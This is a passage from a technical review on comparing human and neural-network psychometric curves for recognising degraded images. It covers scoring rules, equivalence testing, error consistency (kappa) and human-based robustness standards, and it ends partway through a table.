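HMRI is a one-sided score because it doesn't penalize a model for outperforming people. A two-sided score counts gaps in both directions. The simplest one adds the human lead and the model lead, which gives the total area between the curves. The table applies both kinds of score to four invented models, again with a human area of 0.80.

| | Human lead | Model lead | Model's area | HMRI | Total area between the curves |
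|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Model Q | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Model R | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Model S | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Model Q passes the one-sided test perfectly, yet its curve is further from the human curve than Model S's is. Model R's curve has the same area as the human curve, so comparing areas alone would give it a perfect score, although its curve is the furthest of the four from the human curve.

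Shen and colleagues found real cases like Model Q when they measured prediction consistency, which is how often an observer gives a degraded image the same answer as the clean one, whether or not that answer is right. Under Gaussian noise, three models reached an HMRI of 1 on this measure but did not behave like people, because they were more consistent than people over the whole range.

Part of that lead comes from the method. A deterministic model always agrees with itself on an undegraded image, so its consistency curve starts at 100%. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the two human answers must have come from different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clear picture. This difference probably explains much of the lead that all 21 models had over people at low levels of visual change.

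The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues scores models by accuracy difference, which penalises a model for being either more or less accurate than people. The score is the squared difference between a model's accuracy and one person's at each level of degradation, averaged over levels, people and test sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy of the 52 models, at 82.9%, and beat people by a wide margin overall. Its accuracy difference was 0.040, a typical gap of about 20 percentage points. CLIP's accuracy was only 70.8%, but it had the smallest accuracy difference, 0.023, or a typical gap of about 15 points. A score that penalised only accuracy below the human level would favour Noisy Student instead.

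Because the gap is squared, the score doesn't show whether a model was more or less accurate than people, so it should be reported alongside the model's accuracy. One of the BiT-M networks had the same accuracy difference as Noisy Student, 0.040, with an accuracy of only 67.9%. The score also leaves out the easiest level of each degradation and every level at which people average below 20% correct. There are sensible reasons for this, but a model could differ from people at both ends of the curve without affecting its score.

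An engineer who wants a system to cope with whatever people can, as Hu and colleagues require for machine vision, needs a one-sided score, while a scientist who wants a model of human vision needs a two-sided one. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) favor the two-sided approach in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, arguing that superhuman performance makes a model easy to tell from a person. By that standard, the noise-trained VGG-19 of Jang and colleagues is a worse match than its low thresholds suggest, because it tolerated more noise than all 20 participants.

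### Comparing fitted parameters

Fitted parameters can show whether two curves differ in threshold, in slope or at the ends, but areas cannot. Because the parameters have different units, it is useful to divide each difference by that parameter's standard deviation across people. Suppose people's midpoints on the SSNR scale average 0.26 (standard deviation 0.03), their widths average 0.40 (0.05) and their lapse rates average 0.03 (0.02). A model with a midpoint of 0.29, a width of 0.60 and a lapse rate of 0.03 is 1, 4 and 0 standard deviations from the average person. Its accuracy declines much more gradually than people's. Comparing areas would mostly miss this, because widening a symmetric curve around its midpoint barely changes the area.

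Parameter distances also have weaknesses. A slightly wider curve with a lower lapse rate can fit the same answers almost as well, so two sets of parameters may look far apart while their curves nearly coincide. If the comparison leaves a parameter out, different curves can also look alike. *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* (2016), which compares how groups of patients respond to a drug, warns that curves with the same location and shape can still be very different. Observers A and B in the section on fitting, for example, shared a midpoint and a width, but one reached 98% correct and the other 85%. The drug study suggests testing all the parameters together, which works only if both curves come from the same formula.

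Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, note that psychophysicists often just look at the estimates and their standard errors and judge by eye. They recommend a formal comparison of models instead. A common version is the likelihood-ratio test. The researcher fits the two observers' answers twice, first with one midpoint and one width for both, then with separate values for each. The separate fit always has at least as high a likelihood, because it has more freedom. The question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, and the test statistic is

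$$2\,(\ell_{\text{separate}}-\ell_{\text{shared}})$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the best fit. If the shared fit has a log-likelihood of −812.4 and the separate fit −808.1, the statistic is 8.6. With two extra parameters, the chi-square distribution puts the 5% cut-off at 5.99, and a value of 8.6 or more would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Sharing only the width, or only the midpoint, then helps to locate the difference.

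Simulation can replace the chi-square cut-off when there are few trials. *A robust method for measuring an individual's sensitivity to facial expressions* tests whether one person's curves for happy and fearful faces differ by simulating the observer 10,000 times and counting how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* tried both methods on its own curves and got similar results. Both methods treat the answers as independent, so photographs that nearly everyone gets wrong can make a difference look more certain than it is.

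### Why failing to find a difference is not a match

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that a non-significant result only means that the data contain too little evidence of a difference. The difference may be zero, or the experiment may be too small to detect it, so a non-significant likelihood-ratio test is not enough to conclude that the model matches people.

Suppose people are right on 60% of images at some noise level and a model is right on 50%. The gap is 0.6 standard errors with 20 answers from each, 1.8 with 160, and 4.5 with 1,000. Only the last is above the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. The same model therefore "matches" people in the two smaller experiments and fails in the largest, so this rule gives researchers an incentive to collect less data.

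This mistake is also easy to make in less obvious ways. One is to declare a match whenever a model's threshold falls inside the 95% confidence interval of the human mean. That interval narrows as more people are tested, so a small human sample makes a match easier, and with a large enough sample even a tiny difference counts as a mismatch. Shen and colleagues treat two human curves as the same if their 83% confidence intervals overlap, and propose reusing the human data from one kind of noise for another. But the intervals can overlap even when the difference is large enough to make the reused data misleading.

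Feather and colleagues propose a better standard, but part of their rule has the same flaw. A model passes if it is no further from individual people than people are from one another. They apply this mainly to brain activity, but intend it for behaviour too. Formally, a statistical test must fail to distinguish the model-to-person distances from the person-to-person ones, and the model's distances must not be systematically larger, judged by their average or median. Five people provide only five model-to-person distances and ten person-to-person ones, so a model can easily meet the first condition by chance. The second condition gives some protection, but they don't set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

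### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference between the observers is too large. They count as equivalent only if the data reject it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test must then reject a difference at or above the margin, and the other must reject a difference at or below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

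Suppose the margin for the threshold is 0.04 on the SSNR scale, and the model's threshold is 0.015 above the human average. The verdict depends on how precisely the experiment measured this difference:

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | −0.018 to 0.048 | No difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.010 | −0.001 to 0.031 | No difference found | Equivalent |
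| 0.005 | 0.007 to 0.023 | Difference found | Equivalent |

In the first row, the experiment is too imprecise to support either conclusion. In the last row, the difference is real but too small to matter. More data now helps a model that is truly close to people. For the one-sided claim that the model tolerates at least as much noise as people, the researcher needs only the test against a threshold 0.04 higher than people's.

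The same idea works for whole curves. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, measure the distance between two fitted curves as either the largest vertical gap or the squared gap summed along the axis. If the measured distance is below the margin, they refit both curves under the condition that the distance equals the margin. They then simulate many data sets from the refitted curves and compute the distance in each. The curves count as equivalent if the measured distance is below the 5th percentile of the simulated distances. The method assumes measurements with normally distributed errors, so a psychophysicist would have to simulate right and wrong answers instead. *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) extends the method to curves with some parameters in common, which would suit two observers with the same guess rate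 of 1/16.

The choice of distance measure matters, especially for steep curves. Take two logistic curves in a 16-way task with a lapse rate of 2% and midpoints 0.03 apart. The largest gap between them is 38 percentage points if both have a width of 0.10, but only 8 points if both have a width of 0.50. The area between them is about 0.028 in both cases. The largest gap is the stricter measure, and *Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials* (2024) notes that it is easy to interpret. But a model can fail on it because of a small shift in threshold where accuracy falls steeply.

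### Setting the margin from differences between people

The result depends on the margin, and *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* calls choosing it "a delicate problem". For some comparisons, drug regulators set a fixed margin, requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of two drugs' levels in the body to lie between 80% and 125%. Psychophysicists could base the margin on how much people differ from one another. If people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.04, a model whose threshold is within 0.04 of the human average is about as typical as many individual people.

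To set a margin for whole curves, the researcher could leave out one person at a time and measure how far that person's curve lies from the average of the others. However, the average is shallower than most individual curves, so a model could match it without resembling any one person. Comparing the model with each person separately, as Feather and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

A margin based on five people is very uncertain. If their thresholds follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 20 people, the range narrows to 0.76 to 1.5 times.

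Imprecise measurement also widens the margin, because the spread of measured thresholds includes the error in each person's estimate. If the measured standard deviation is 0.04 and each threshold has a standard error of 0.03, the true spread between people is √(0.0016 − 0.0009) = 0.026. With a margin of 0.026, the model in the middle row of the table no longer passes, because its interval extends to 0.031.

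## Equal curves with different errors on individual images

A pooled psychometric curve shows how many images an observer recognises at each level of degradation, but not which ones. A model's curve can therefore match the human curve at every level even if the model and humans fail to recognise quite different photographs.

Two hypothetical observers, A and B, view the same ten photographs in noise. Each recognises a photograph whenever the SSNR is at or above that observer's image threshold for it, and never guesses. A's thresholds rise in steps of 0.05, from 0.10 for photo 1 to 0.55 for photo 10. B has the same ten thresholds in reverse order, so photo 1 is the hardest for B and photo 10 the easiest.

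| SSNR | Accuracy of each observer | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 10 | 1 | none |
| 0.45 | 80% | 9 and 10 | 1 and 2 | none |
| 0.30 | 50% | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | none |
| 0.20 | 30% | 4 to 10 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 |

The two curves are identical, yet A and B never miss the same photograph at any level where their accuracy is at least 50%. Below 50%, each misses more than half of the set, so they must share some misses. Separate curves for each category would not show the difference either if the thresholds were reversed within every category.

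### Error consistency

To detect such differences, researchers have to compare answers image by image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed doing this with error consistency, which they measure with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Let *c*ₒ be the proportion of images on which they agree, and let *p* and *q* be their accuracies. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a proportion *c*ₑ of the images by chance:

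$$c_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_o - c_e}{1-c_e}$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the images by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they miss exactly the same images. For A and B, kappa is −0.25 at an SSNR of 0.45 and −1 at 0.30, where each is right whenever the other is wrong.

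The correction for chance is needed because accurate observers agree on most images, whichever images they get wrong. Two independent observers who are each 95% correct agree on 90.5% of images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that *c*ₒ − *c*ₑ is exactly twice the covariance between the two observers' records of right and wrong answers. Kappa therefore measures whether the same images are hard for both observers.

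Kappa should be computed separately at each level of degradation. Suppose two observers make independent errors, and both are right on 90% of images in light noise and 30% in heavy noise. Kappa is 0 at each level. If a researcher pools the two levels, both observers are 60% correct and agree on 70% of the images. Chance predicts 52% agreement, so kappa is 0.375. It rises only because heavy noise is harder than light noise for both observers.

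Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answers observers give. It is the same whether two people both call a dog "cat" or one says "cat" and the other says "truck". Xu and colleagues therefore also counted how often two observers who both missed an image gave the same wrong answer. In low-contrast images, people agreed strongly about which objects they could not recognise, but much less about what they mistook them for.

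### The limit set by unequal accuracy

If one observer is right on 90% of the images and another on 60%, at least 30% of the images must be right for one and wrong for the other. They can agree on at most 70%. Chance predicts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, so

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{0.70-0.58}{1-0.58} = 0.29$$

In general, when *p* is the lower accuracy and *q* the higher, *c*ₒ cannot exceed 1 − (*q* − *p*), and the limit works out as

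$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2p(1-q)}{p+q-2pq}$$

This equals 1 only if the accuracies are equal, so two observers can agree fully at every level only if their curves match. Matching curves don't guarantee agreement, however, since A and B in the example have matching curves but a negative kappa at every level.

A given gap in accuracy between two observers limits their kappa more near the top of the curve. Accuracies of 65% and 35% are 30 points apart but still allow a kappa of up to 0.45. An observer who is always right has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes errors, however few.

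This limit affects how to read some of the early results. In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted an answer as correct if it named the shape. Kappa was 0.33 on average between people, 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. They took such low values as a sign that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

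But people named the shape in about 78% of these pictures, and each of the two networks in only 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa cannot exceed about 0.12, and the networks' kappa with people was more than half of that. Their low kappa therefore adds little to what the accuracies had already shown. The two networks were equally accurate, so their kappa with each other isn't limited in this way. It was 0.71, which is good evidence that CORnet-S behaves much more like an ordinary network than its design would suggest.

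### How uncertain kappa is

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) consider a model that, on a fraction *c* of the images, copies whether a person was right or wrong. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the person. They prove that kappa then equals *c*, so a kappa of 0.4 is what one would see if the model copied 40% of the person's successes and failures.

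When the accuracies differ, *c* has to be multiplied by a correction. If the person's accuracy is *q* and the model's is *p*,

$$\kappa = c \cdot \frac{2q(1-q)}{p+q-2pq}$$

The correction depends on who copies from whom. At accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the maximum kappa of 0.29 corresponds to copying two thirds of the answers if the weaker observer copies the stronger, but only a quarter if the stronger copies the weaker. No correction is needed when the copied observer is right half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models with people at degradation levels where people are about 50% correct, which is the human threshold on a psychometric curve. Unequal accuracy still limits kappa there, so a model that is 80% correct cannot have a kappa above 0.40.

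Early studies mostly reported kappa without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues compute an interval by randomly drawing images from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. They recalculate kappa for many such sets and take the middle 95% of the results.

The intervals are wide. If two observers are each 50% correct and their true kappa is 0.5, an experiment with 160 images, the number used at one level of the 16-category experiments, measures kappa to within about 0.13, and one with 1,000 images measures it to within about 0.05. The intervals are wider near the top and bottom of the curve, and small samples tend to underestimate kappa because one observer may happen to make no errors. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 trials per observer and aiming for about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%.

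They then recalculated the published scores of the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues had compared with people in 2021. People still agreed more with one another than with any model, though this is partly expected because their accuracies are also closer to one another's. Kappa can separate people from most models, but it often can't separate models that rank close together. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In resampled data, the rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score, a popular ranking of models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second.

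### Agreement as images get worse

Xu and colleagues plotted both accuracy and kappa against the level of degradation, using the same 2021 data. People agreed more with each other than with almost all of the models. Under mild degradation, vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks, but their errors were less like people's. Under heavy blur or heavy noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero, while vision-language models kept an unusually high kappa under blur.

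The figures for heavy degradation are hard to interpret because convolutional networks are also much less accurate than people there. That gap limits how well they can agree with people, so it must account for some of the fall in agreement. Xu and colleagues divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people, which corrects for noisy human answers but not for a gap in accuracy. The result for mild degradation is more informative, since the more accurate models agreed less with people.

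Newer models do better on one related test. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those had a kappa of at least 0.49, the average between two people. All four are commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. When each person was scored against the other nine, the results ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the best models were within the human range.

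Accuracy limits how high kappa can be, so Athreya and Malladi are only partly right that it leaves kappa free to vary. People averaged 72% correct on the silhouettes, so a model that was right on 95% of them could not have had a kappa above about 0.24. A model could reach 0.49 only if it was right on about 89% or fewer. Some models had lower kappas than the leaders at similar accuracy, which this limit cannot explain. With only 80 images, though, each kappa is uncertain by nearly 0.2 either way, and luck probably helped the top four of the 45 models. The silhouettes also have no levels of degradation, so this test cannot show whether the agreement would persist as the images got worse.

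### Thresholds for individual photographs

Kappa compares two observers at one level at a time, but their image thresholds can also be compared directly, as Jang and colleagues did in their second experiment. Twenty people watched each of 800 photographs emerge from pixel noise as the SSNR rose from 0 in steps of 0.025 every 400 milliseconds. They pressed a key when they felt able to name the object. A correct answer earned 200 points if given immediately but only 6 if given on the clean image, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Points determined pay, so participants had reason to answer both early and correctly.

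People were right on 90.3% of the trials. Each photograph's human threshold was the average SSNR at which people correctly named it. For the networks, the researchers combined each photograph with 50 noise patterns at each of 20 SSNRs, fitted a logistic function to the results and took the SSNR at which it reached 90% correct, to match human accuracy.

The thresholds of a standard VGG-19 correlated with the human thresholds at 0.24, and those of the noise-trained version at 0.53. Both networks had received the same amount of extra training on the 16 categories, the standard one on clean photographs only and the other on noisy ones too, so the amount of training on the categories cannot explain the difference. When the researchers randomly split the 20 people into two groups of ten, the groups' average thresholds had a correlation of 0.94.

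That last figure is the right standard for a model of the average person, but it is too strict for a model that only needs to resemble some person. Averages over ten people are much steadier than one person's thresholds. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the correlation between two individuals, *r*, to the correlation between two averages of ten:

$$0.94 = \frac{10r}{1+9r}$$

This gives an *r* of about 0.61. By the same reasoning, one person's thresholds should correlate at about 0.77 with the average of the other 19. The noise-trained network's 0.53 is still clearly lower. The network also had an advantage, because its thresholds were averages over 50 noise patterns, while each person saw each photograph once.

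A correlation between image thresholds does not depend on their overall level. If a network needed exactly half as much signal as people for every photograph, the correlation would be 1, but its curve would lie far from theirs. Matching curves show that the thresholds are the same overall, but individual photographs may still have different thresholds for people and the network. Only a perfect correlation and a perfect curve match together would show that every image has the same threshold for both. The noise-trained VGG-19 falls short on both measures, because its correlation with people was imperfect and it tolerated more noise than any of the 20 people in the first experiment.

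Some of the correlation may also come from simple properties of the photographs. Almost any observer should be able to recognise a large, high-contrast object through more noise than a small, pale one. It would be useful to know how well contrast and object size alone predict the human thresholds. If they did nearly as well as the noise-trained network, the network's correlation of 0.53 would be weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do.

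Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, extended this approach to blur. They again used 800 photographs from 16 categories, with 20 people in each condition. Each photograph started out extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on standard images, blurred images, images with one of two kinds of pixel noise, or images with simulated snow, fog and rain. They used the simulated weather only in training, so the study has no human thresholds for it.

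All the networks trained on degraded images had thresholds for individual photographs that correlated more strongly with people's than the standard networks' thresholds did. The correlations were strongest for networks trained on noise, though the conference abstract does not give their size. Networks trained on blur matched people's thresholds less closely than those trained on noise, even though their robustness improved most broadly, with better tolerance of both blur and noise.

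Training on weather helped less. Parde and colleagues think this is because the weather effects were too mild, and they found similarly small gains in robustness from training on mild noise. This explanation is plausible, but fog and snow differ from pixel noise in other ways. A better test would train networks on weather effects that impair recognition as much as the noise did.

### Blurring a model's input

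Wolff and colleagues blurred the images just before classification instead of changing the networks' training, as the studies above did. They used the test sets that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021 and compared the models' answers with those of people who had seen the same images without the extra blur. Their main model was a large open version of CLIP.

| | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
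|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, filter fitted to maximise kappa | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Other researchers had turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier, which had held the record for kappa. They suggested that learning to generate images might have made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank CLIP's images the same way, CLIP scored a higher kappa than Imagen, so Imagen's generative training may have had little to do with its score.

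They attribute the gain to human contrast sensitivity. A 2.5-pixel blur roughly imitates how people see fine stripes in a brief exposure, so it removes detail that the classifier could use but people could not. Most of the other models tested also agreed better with people after some blur, but less well once the blur became too strong.

The best evidence for this explanation is a filter built from published measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which gave a kappa of 0.365. The 2.5-pixel blur was the best of several widths on the test images, and the fitted filter was trained and tested on the same images. The sensitivity filter did about as well without such tuning. However, contrast sensitivity describes how well people see stripes that are only just visible, and it may not describe how well they see the much stronger contrasts in most photographs.

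Wolff and colleagues also worked out the best scores any model could achieve on this benchmark. For a given number of correct answers, they gave each image more weight the more people recognised it, then marked the images with the highest weights as correct. This gives the highest possible average kappa with the people tested. They repeated this for every possible number of correct answers and combined the results across the test conditions to get a frontier of the best combinations of kappa and accuracy. Kappa on this frontier peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and drops to 0 as accuracy approaches 1.

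A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another. For example, if three people each miss two of eight images, one that all three miss and one that the other two get right, kappa between any two of them is 0.33. A model that misses only the shared image has a kappa of 0.60 with each person, because it makes none of their individual errors. The blurred CLIP model, at 0.37, is still far below the frontier.

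### How much of the gain comes from equal accuracy

Blurring brought CLIP's accuracy down to the human level, and equal accuracy raises the maximum possible kappa. But on the average figures, CLIP's kappa was 0.28, far below the maximum of 0.84 for accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72.

A rough calculation shows what a fall in accuracy could do by itself. Treat the averages as if they came from one person and one set of images. A kappa of 0.28 then means that CLIP and the person were both right on 61.4% of the images. The effect of losing six points of accuracy depends on where CLIP loses them:

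| Where CLIP loses six points | Both right afterwards | Kappa afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random among its correct answers | 56.7% | 0.24 |
| Only on images that the person missed | 61.4% | 0.48 |
| As observed with blur | 59.3% | 0.37 |

If the added errors had been random, CLIP would still have fallen to human accuracy, but its kappa would have fallen too. For kappa to reach 0.37, about four of the six accuracy points CLIP lost must have come from images that the person missed, compared with about 1.3 if the losses had been random. By this estimate, kappa rose because blur mostly removed correct answers on images that were also hard for people, and equal accuracy alone explains none of the gain.

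However, the benchmark calculates kappa separately in 46 conditions and then averages the results. In some conditions, the gap between CLIP and people may have been much larger than six points. The limit would then have held kappa down, and blur may have raised kappa by closing the gap. Repeating the calculation in each condition would show how often this happened, which the averages cannot.

The study's other results are mixed on whether accuracy is the main cause of a high kappa. Imagen was as accurate as people but had a kappa of only 0.31, so human-level accuracy is not enough for a high score. But the open CLIP models tended to reach their highest kappa at the amount of blur that brought them to human accuracy. We would expect this if accuracy were the main cause, but also if human-like blur produced both human-like accuracy and human-like errors.

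Wolff and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail. Accuracy fell sharply and kappa was low. This rules out the idea that any loss of information makes a model more human-like. However, accuracy far below the human level also limits how high kappa can be, so comparing this filter with blur is not fair.

A better control would lower CLIP's accuracy to the human level in every condition by other means, such as pixel noise, reduced contrast or a mild version of the opposite filter. These would probably also make CLIP fail on hard images first, which would raise kappa somewhat. If kappa rose to 0.37, human contrast sensitivity would not be needed to explain the gain. A kappa well below 0.37 would make that explanation much stronger.

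Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, cite the blur result as a reason to distrust comparisons between models that differ in many ways at once. They kept the network design and training data fixed and varied only the balance between learning to classify images and learning to model what images look like. Kappa with people was highest for a mixture of the two. But the balance also changed the networks' accuracy on distorted images, so one would again have to compare networks of equal accuracy to know how much of the difference in kappa came from the training method.

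## Whether matching human curves is a good test of robustness

A benchmark could reward models for having human-like psychometric curves instead of high accuracy. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. People's tolerance of degraded images is the right standard for a model.
2. Laboratory curves capture that tolerance.
3. A model that matches people on the degradations in the test will also behave like people on other degradations.
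4. A curve match therefore tests more than accuracy does.

### People as the standard

The clearest case for a human standard comes from safety engineering. Engineers use machine learning for vision because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a car, so they also have no specification to test the finished system against. Hu and colleagues propose a specification based on people's answers, under which a change to an image that does not affect those answers should not affect the system's either. This is a reasonable minimum for a system that takes over a human job, such as watching the road.

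The researchers used a checklist of hazards that can arise between a scene and a vision program to choose eight image changes, including frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask, and said whether each image showed a car. Each change had 1,000 degraded images, and five people judged each one. People also judged the undamaged originals.

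The researchers sorted the degraded images by amount of visual change and compared human accuracy in each narrow band with accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range ends where accuracy becomes significantly lower than on the originals. They did this for ImageNet photographs and, for four of the types of degradation, for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives the upper end of the range for seven of the types.

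| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | |

By this measure, people could still spot cars when blur or noise had removed more than 90% of the visual information. But the ranges are shorter for the small pictures, so they apply only to images like those in the experiment, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The ranges also depend on the task. When Shen and colleagues gave people 16 categories, accuracy in uniform noise began to fall at a visual change of about 0.8, probably because telling a car from a boat or truck takes more information than deciding whether an image contains a car.

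The number of answers also affects the range, because the range ends only where the drop in accuracy is statistically significant. If people are right on 95% of the originals, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs a drop of about 3 percentage points to detect it with 125 answers in a band, but only about 1 point with 1,000. A smaller experiment therefore tends to give a wider range and so a stricter requirement for the system.

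Hu and colleagues then tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of original images and on 99.08% of images with noise inside the human-tolerated range. The average loss was 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the upper confidence limit was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.45 points. To pass, the model needed a limit of zero or less.

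That rule is too strict. A model that lost no accuracy would pass only about 5% of the time, because the upper limit would usually be above zero by chance. ResNet-50 would have passed if the rule had allowed a loss of 1.5 points.

The small loss could still be serious, because accuracy also counts correct "no car" answers. Only about ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are cars. If cars were equally rare in the test, always answering "no car" would score about 99%, and a loss of 0.45 points could mean missing nearly half the cars. A safety test should report missed cars and false alarms separately.

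### When models see better than people

One objection to a human standard is that a two-sided match would penalise models for outperforming people, even when that ability is useful. On Li and colleagues' images covered with geometric shapes, the best classifier was right twice as often as the best person. A car should detect a half-hidden cyclist even if people would not.

Whether this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. For safety, a one-sided score is enough, and human tolerance is only a minimum. People crash in fog, so a regulator may reasonably require a model to do better than people do.

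If the goal is to make a system predictable to its users, there is some reason to count both the images where it does worse than people and those where it does better, because a person who supervises a system will tend to assume that it sees what they see. The two kinds of difference should have different weights, though. The worst surprise is a failure on an image the person finds easy. Success on an image the person finds impossible does less harm, although the person may override a correct warning.

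A scientist who wants to model human vision should penalise a model equally for exceeding human accuracy and for falling short of it. But high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a machine sees differently from people. The machine could use the same features with less internal noise, and people who practised recognising objects in noise became more accurate while still seeing as people do. Wolff and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not use.

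Measured human curves also set a fairer standard than an assumed perfect observer, because they include people's mistakes and their failures under heavy blur. Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

### What a laboratory curve captures

Test scores can misrepresent what an observer can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains why by borrowing a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float because they know that unsupported things fall. Their poor hand control hides this knowledge.

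Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One example in the paper concerns the steepness of an accuracy curve. Ullman and colleagues had shown people and networks small pieces of photographs. People's accuracy collapsed when a piece became slightly smaller than a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues took this as a fundamental difference between human and machine vision.

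But they had selected the pieces using people's answers. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with pieces selected for a network, and the network's accuracy also dropped sharply. The same bias could arise with degraded photographs if a researcher kept only those that people recognise easily. It is safer to choose the photographs without looking at people's or the network's answers.

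The usual 200-millisecond exposure and noise mask impose machine-like limits on people, so they probably understate how much image degradation people tolerate in ordinary life. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, a mask greatly reduced people's accuracy on partly hidden objects. Drivers can look again as the view changes, so a system could meet Hu and colleagues' requirements and still miss a car that any driver would recognise on a second look. The easy car-or-no-car task has the opposite effect because it widens the tolerated range, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

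Screen size and viewing distance matter mostly for fine detail. On the laboratory screen, a 2.5-pixel blur roughly imitates human vision. If that blur stays the same in degrees of visual angle, halving the viewing distance reduces it to 1.25 pixels, which could help people when images are slightly blurred. But with 10 pixels of added blur, the total would fall only from 10.3 to 10.1 pixels, so the blur curve should barely change at heavy blur.

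Longer viewing only partly solves the problem. Wolff and colleagues note that people then move their eyes several times and make fewer errors, and that a larger share of the remaining errors comes from lapses of attention. Such errors are little help in identifying which images are hard to see. Brief exposures are better for comparing patterns of errors, but longer ones give a better estimate of what people can recognise in daily life.

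Models have performance limits too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities. SmolVLM2's refusals are an example, since the model named most of the clean images correctly once it had to choose. Such masking matters a lot to a scientist who wants to know what the model can see, but it matters less for safety, because a car that misses a pedestrian due to a badly chosen answer format is as dangerous as one that cannot recognise pedestrians.

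### Distortion-specific training

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from tested to untested degradations. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories, using different kinds of degraded images. Two of the degradations were uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy in percent at one level of each, where chance is 6.25%.

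| Training images | Clean colour | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 96.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
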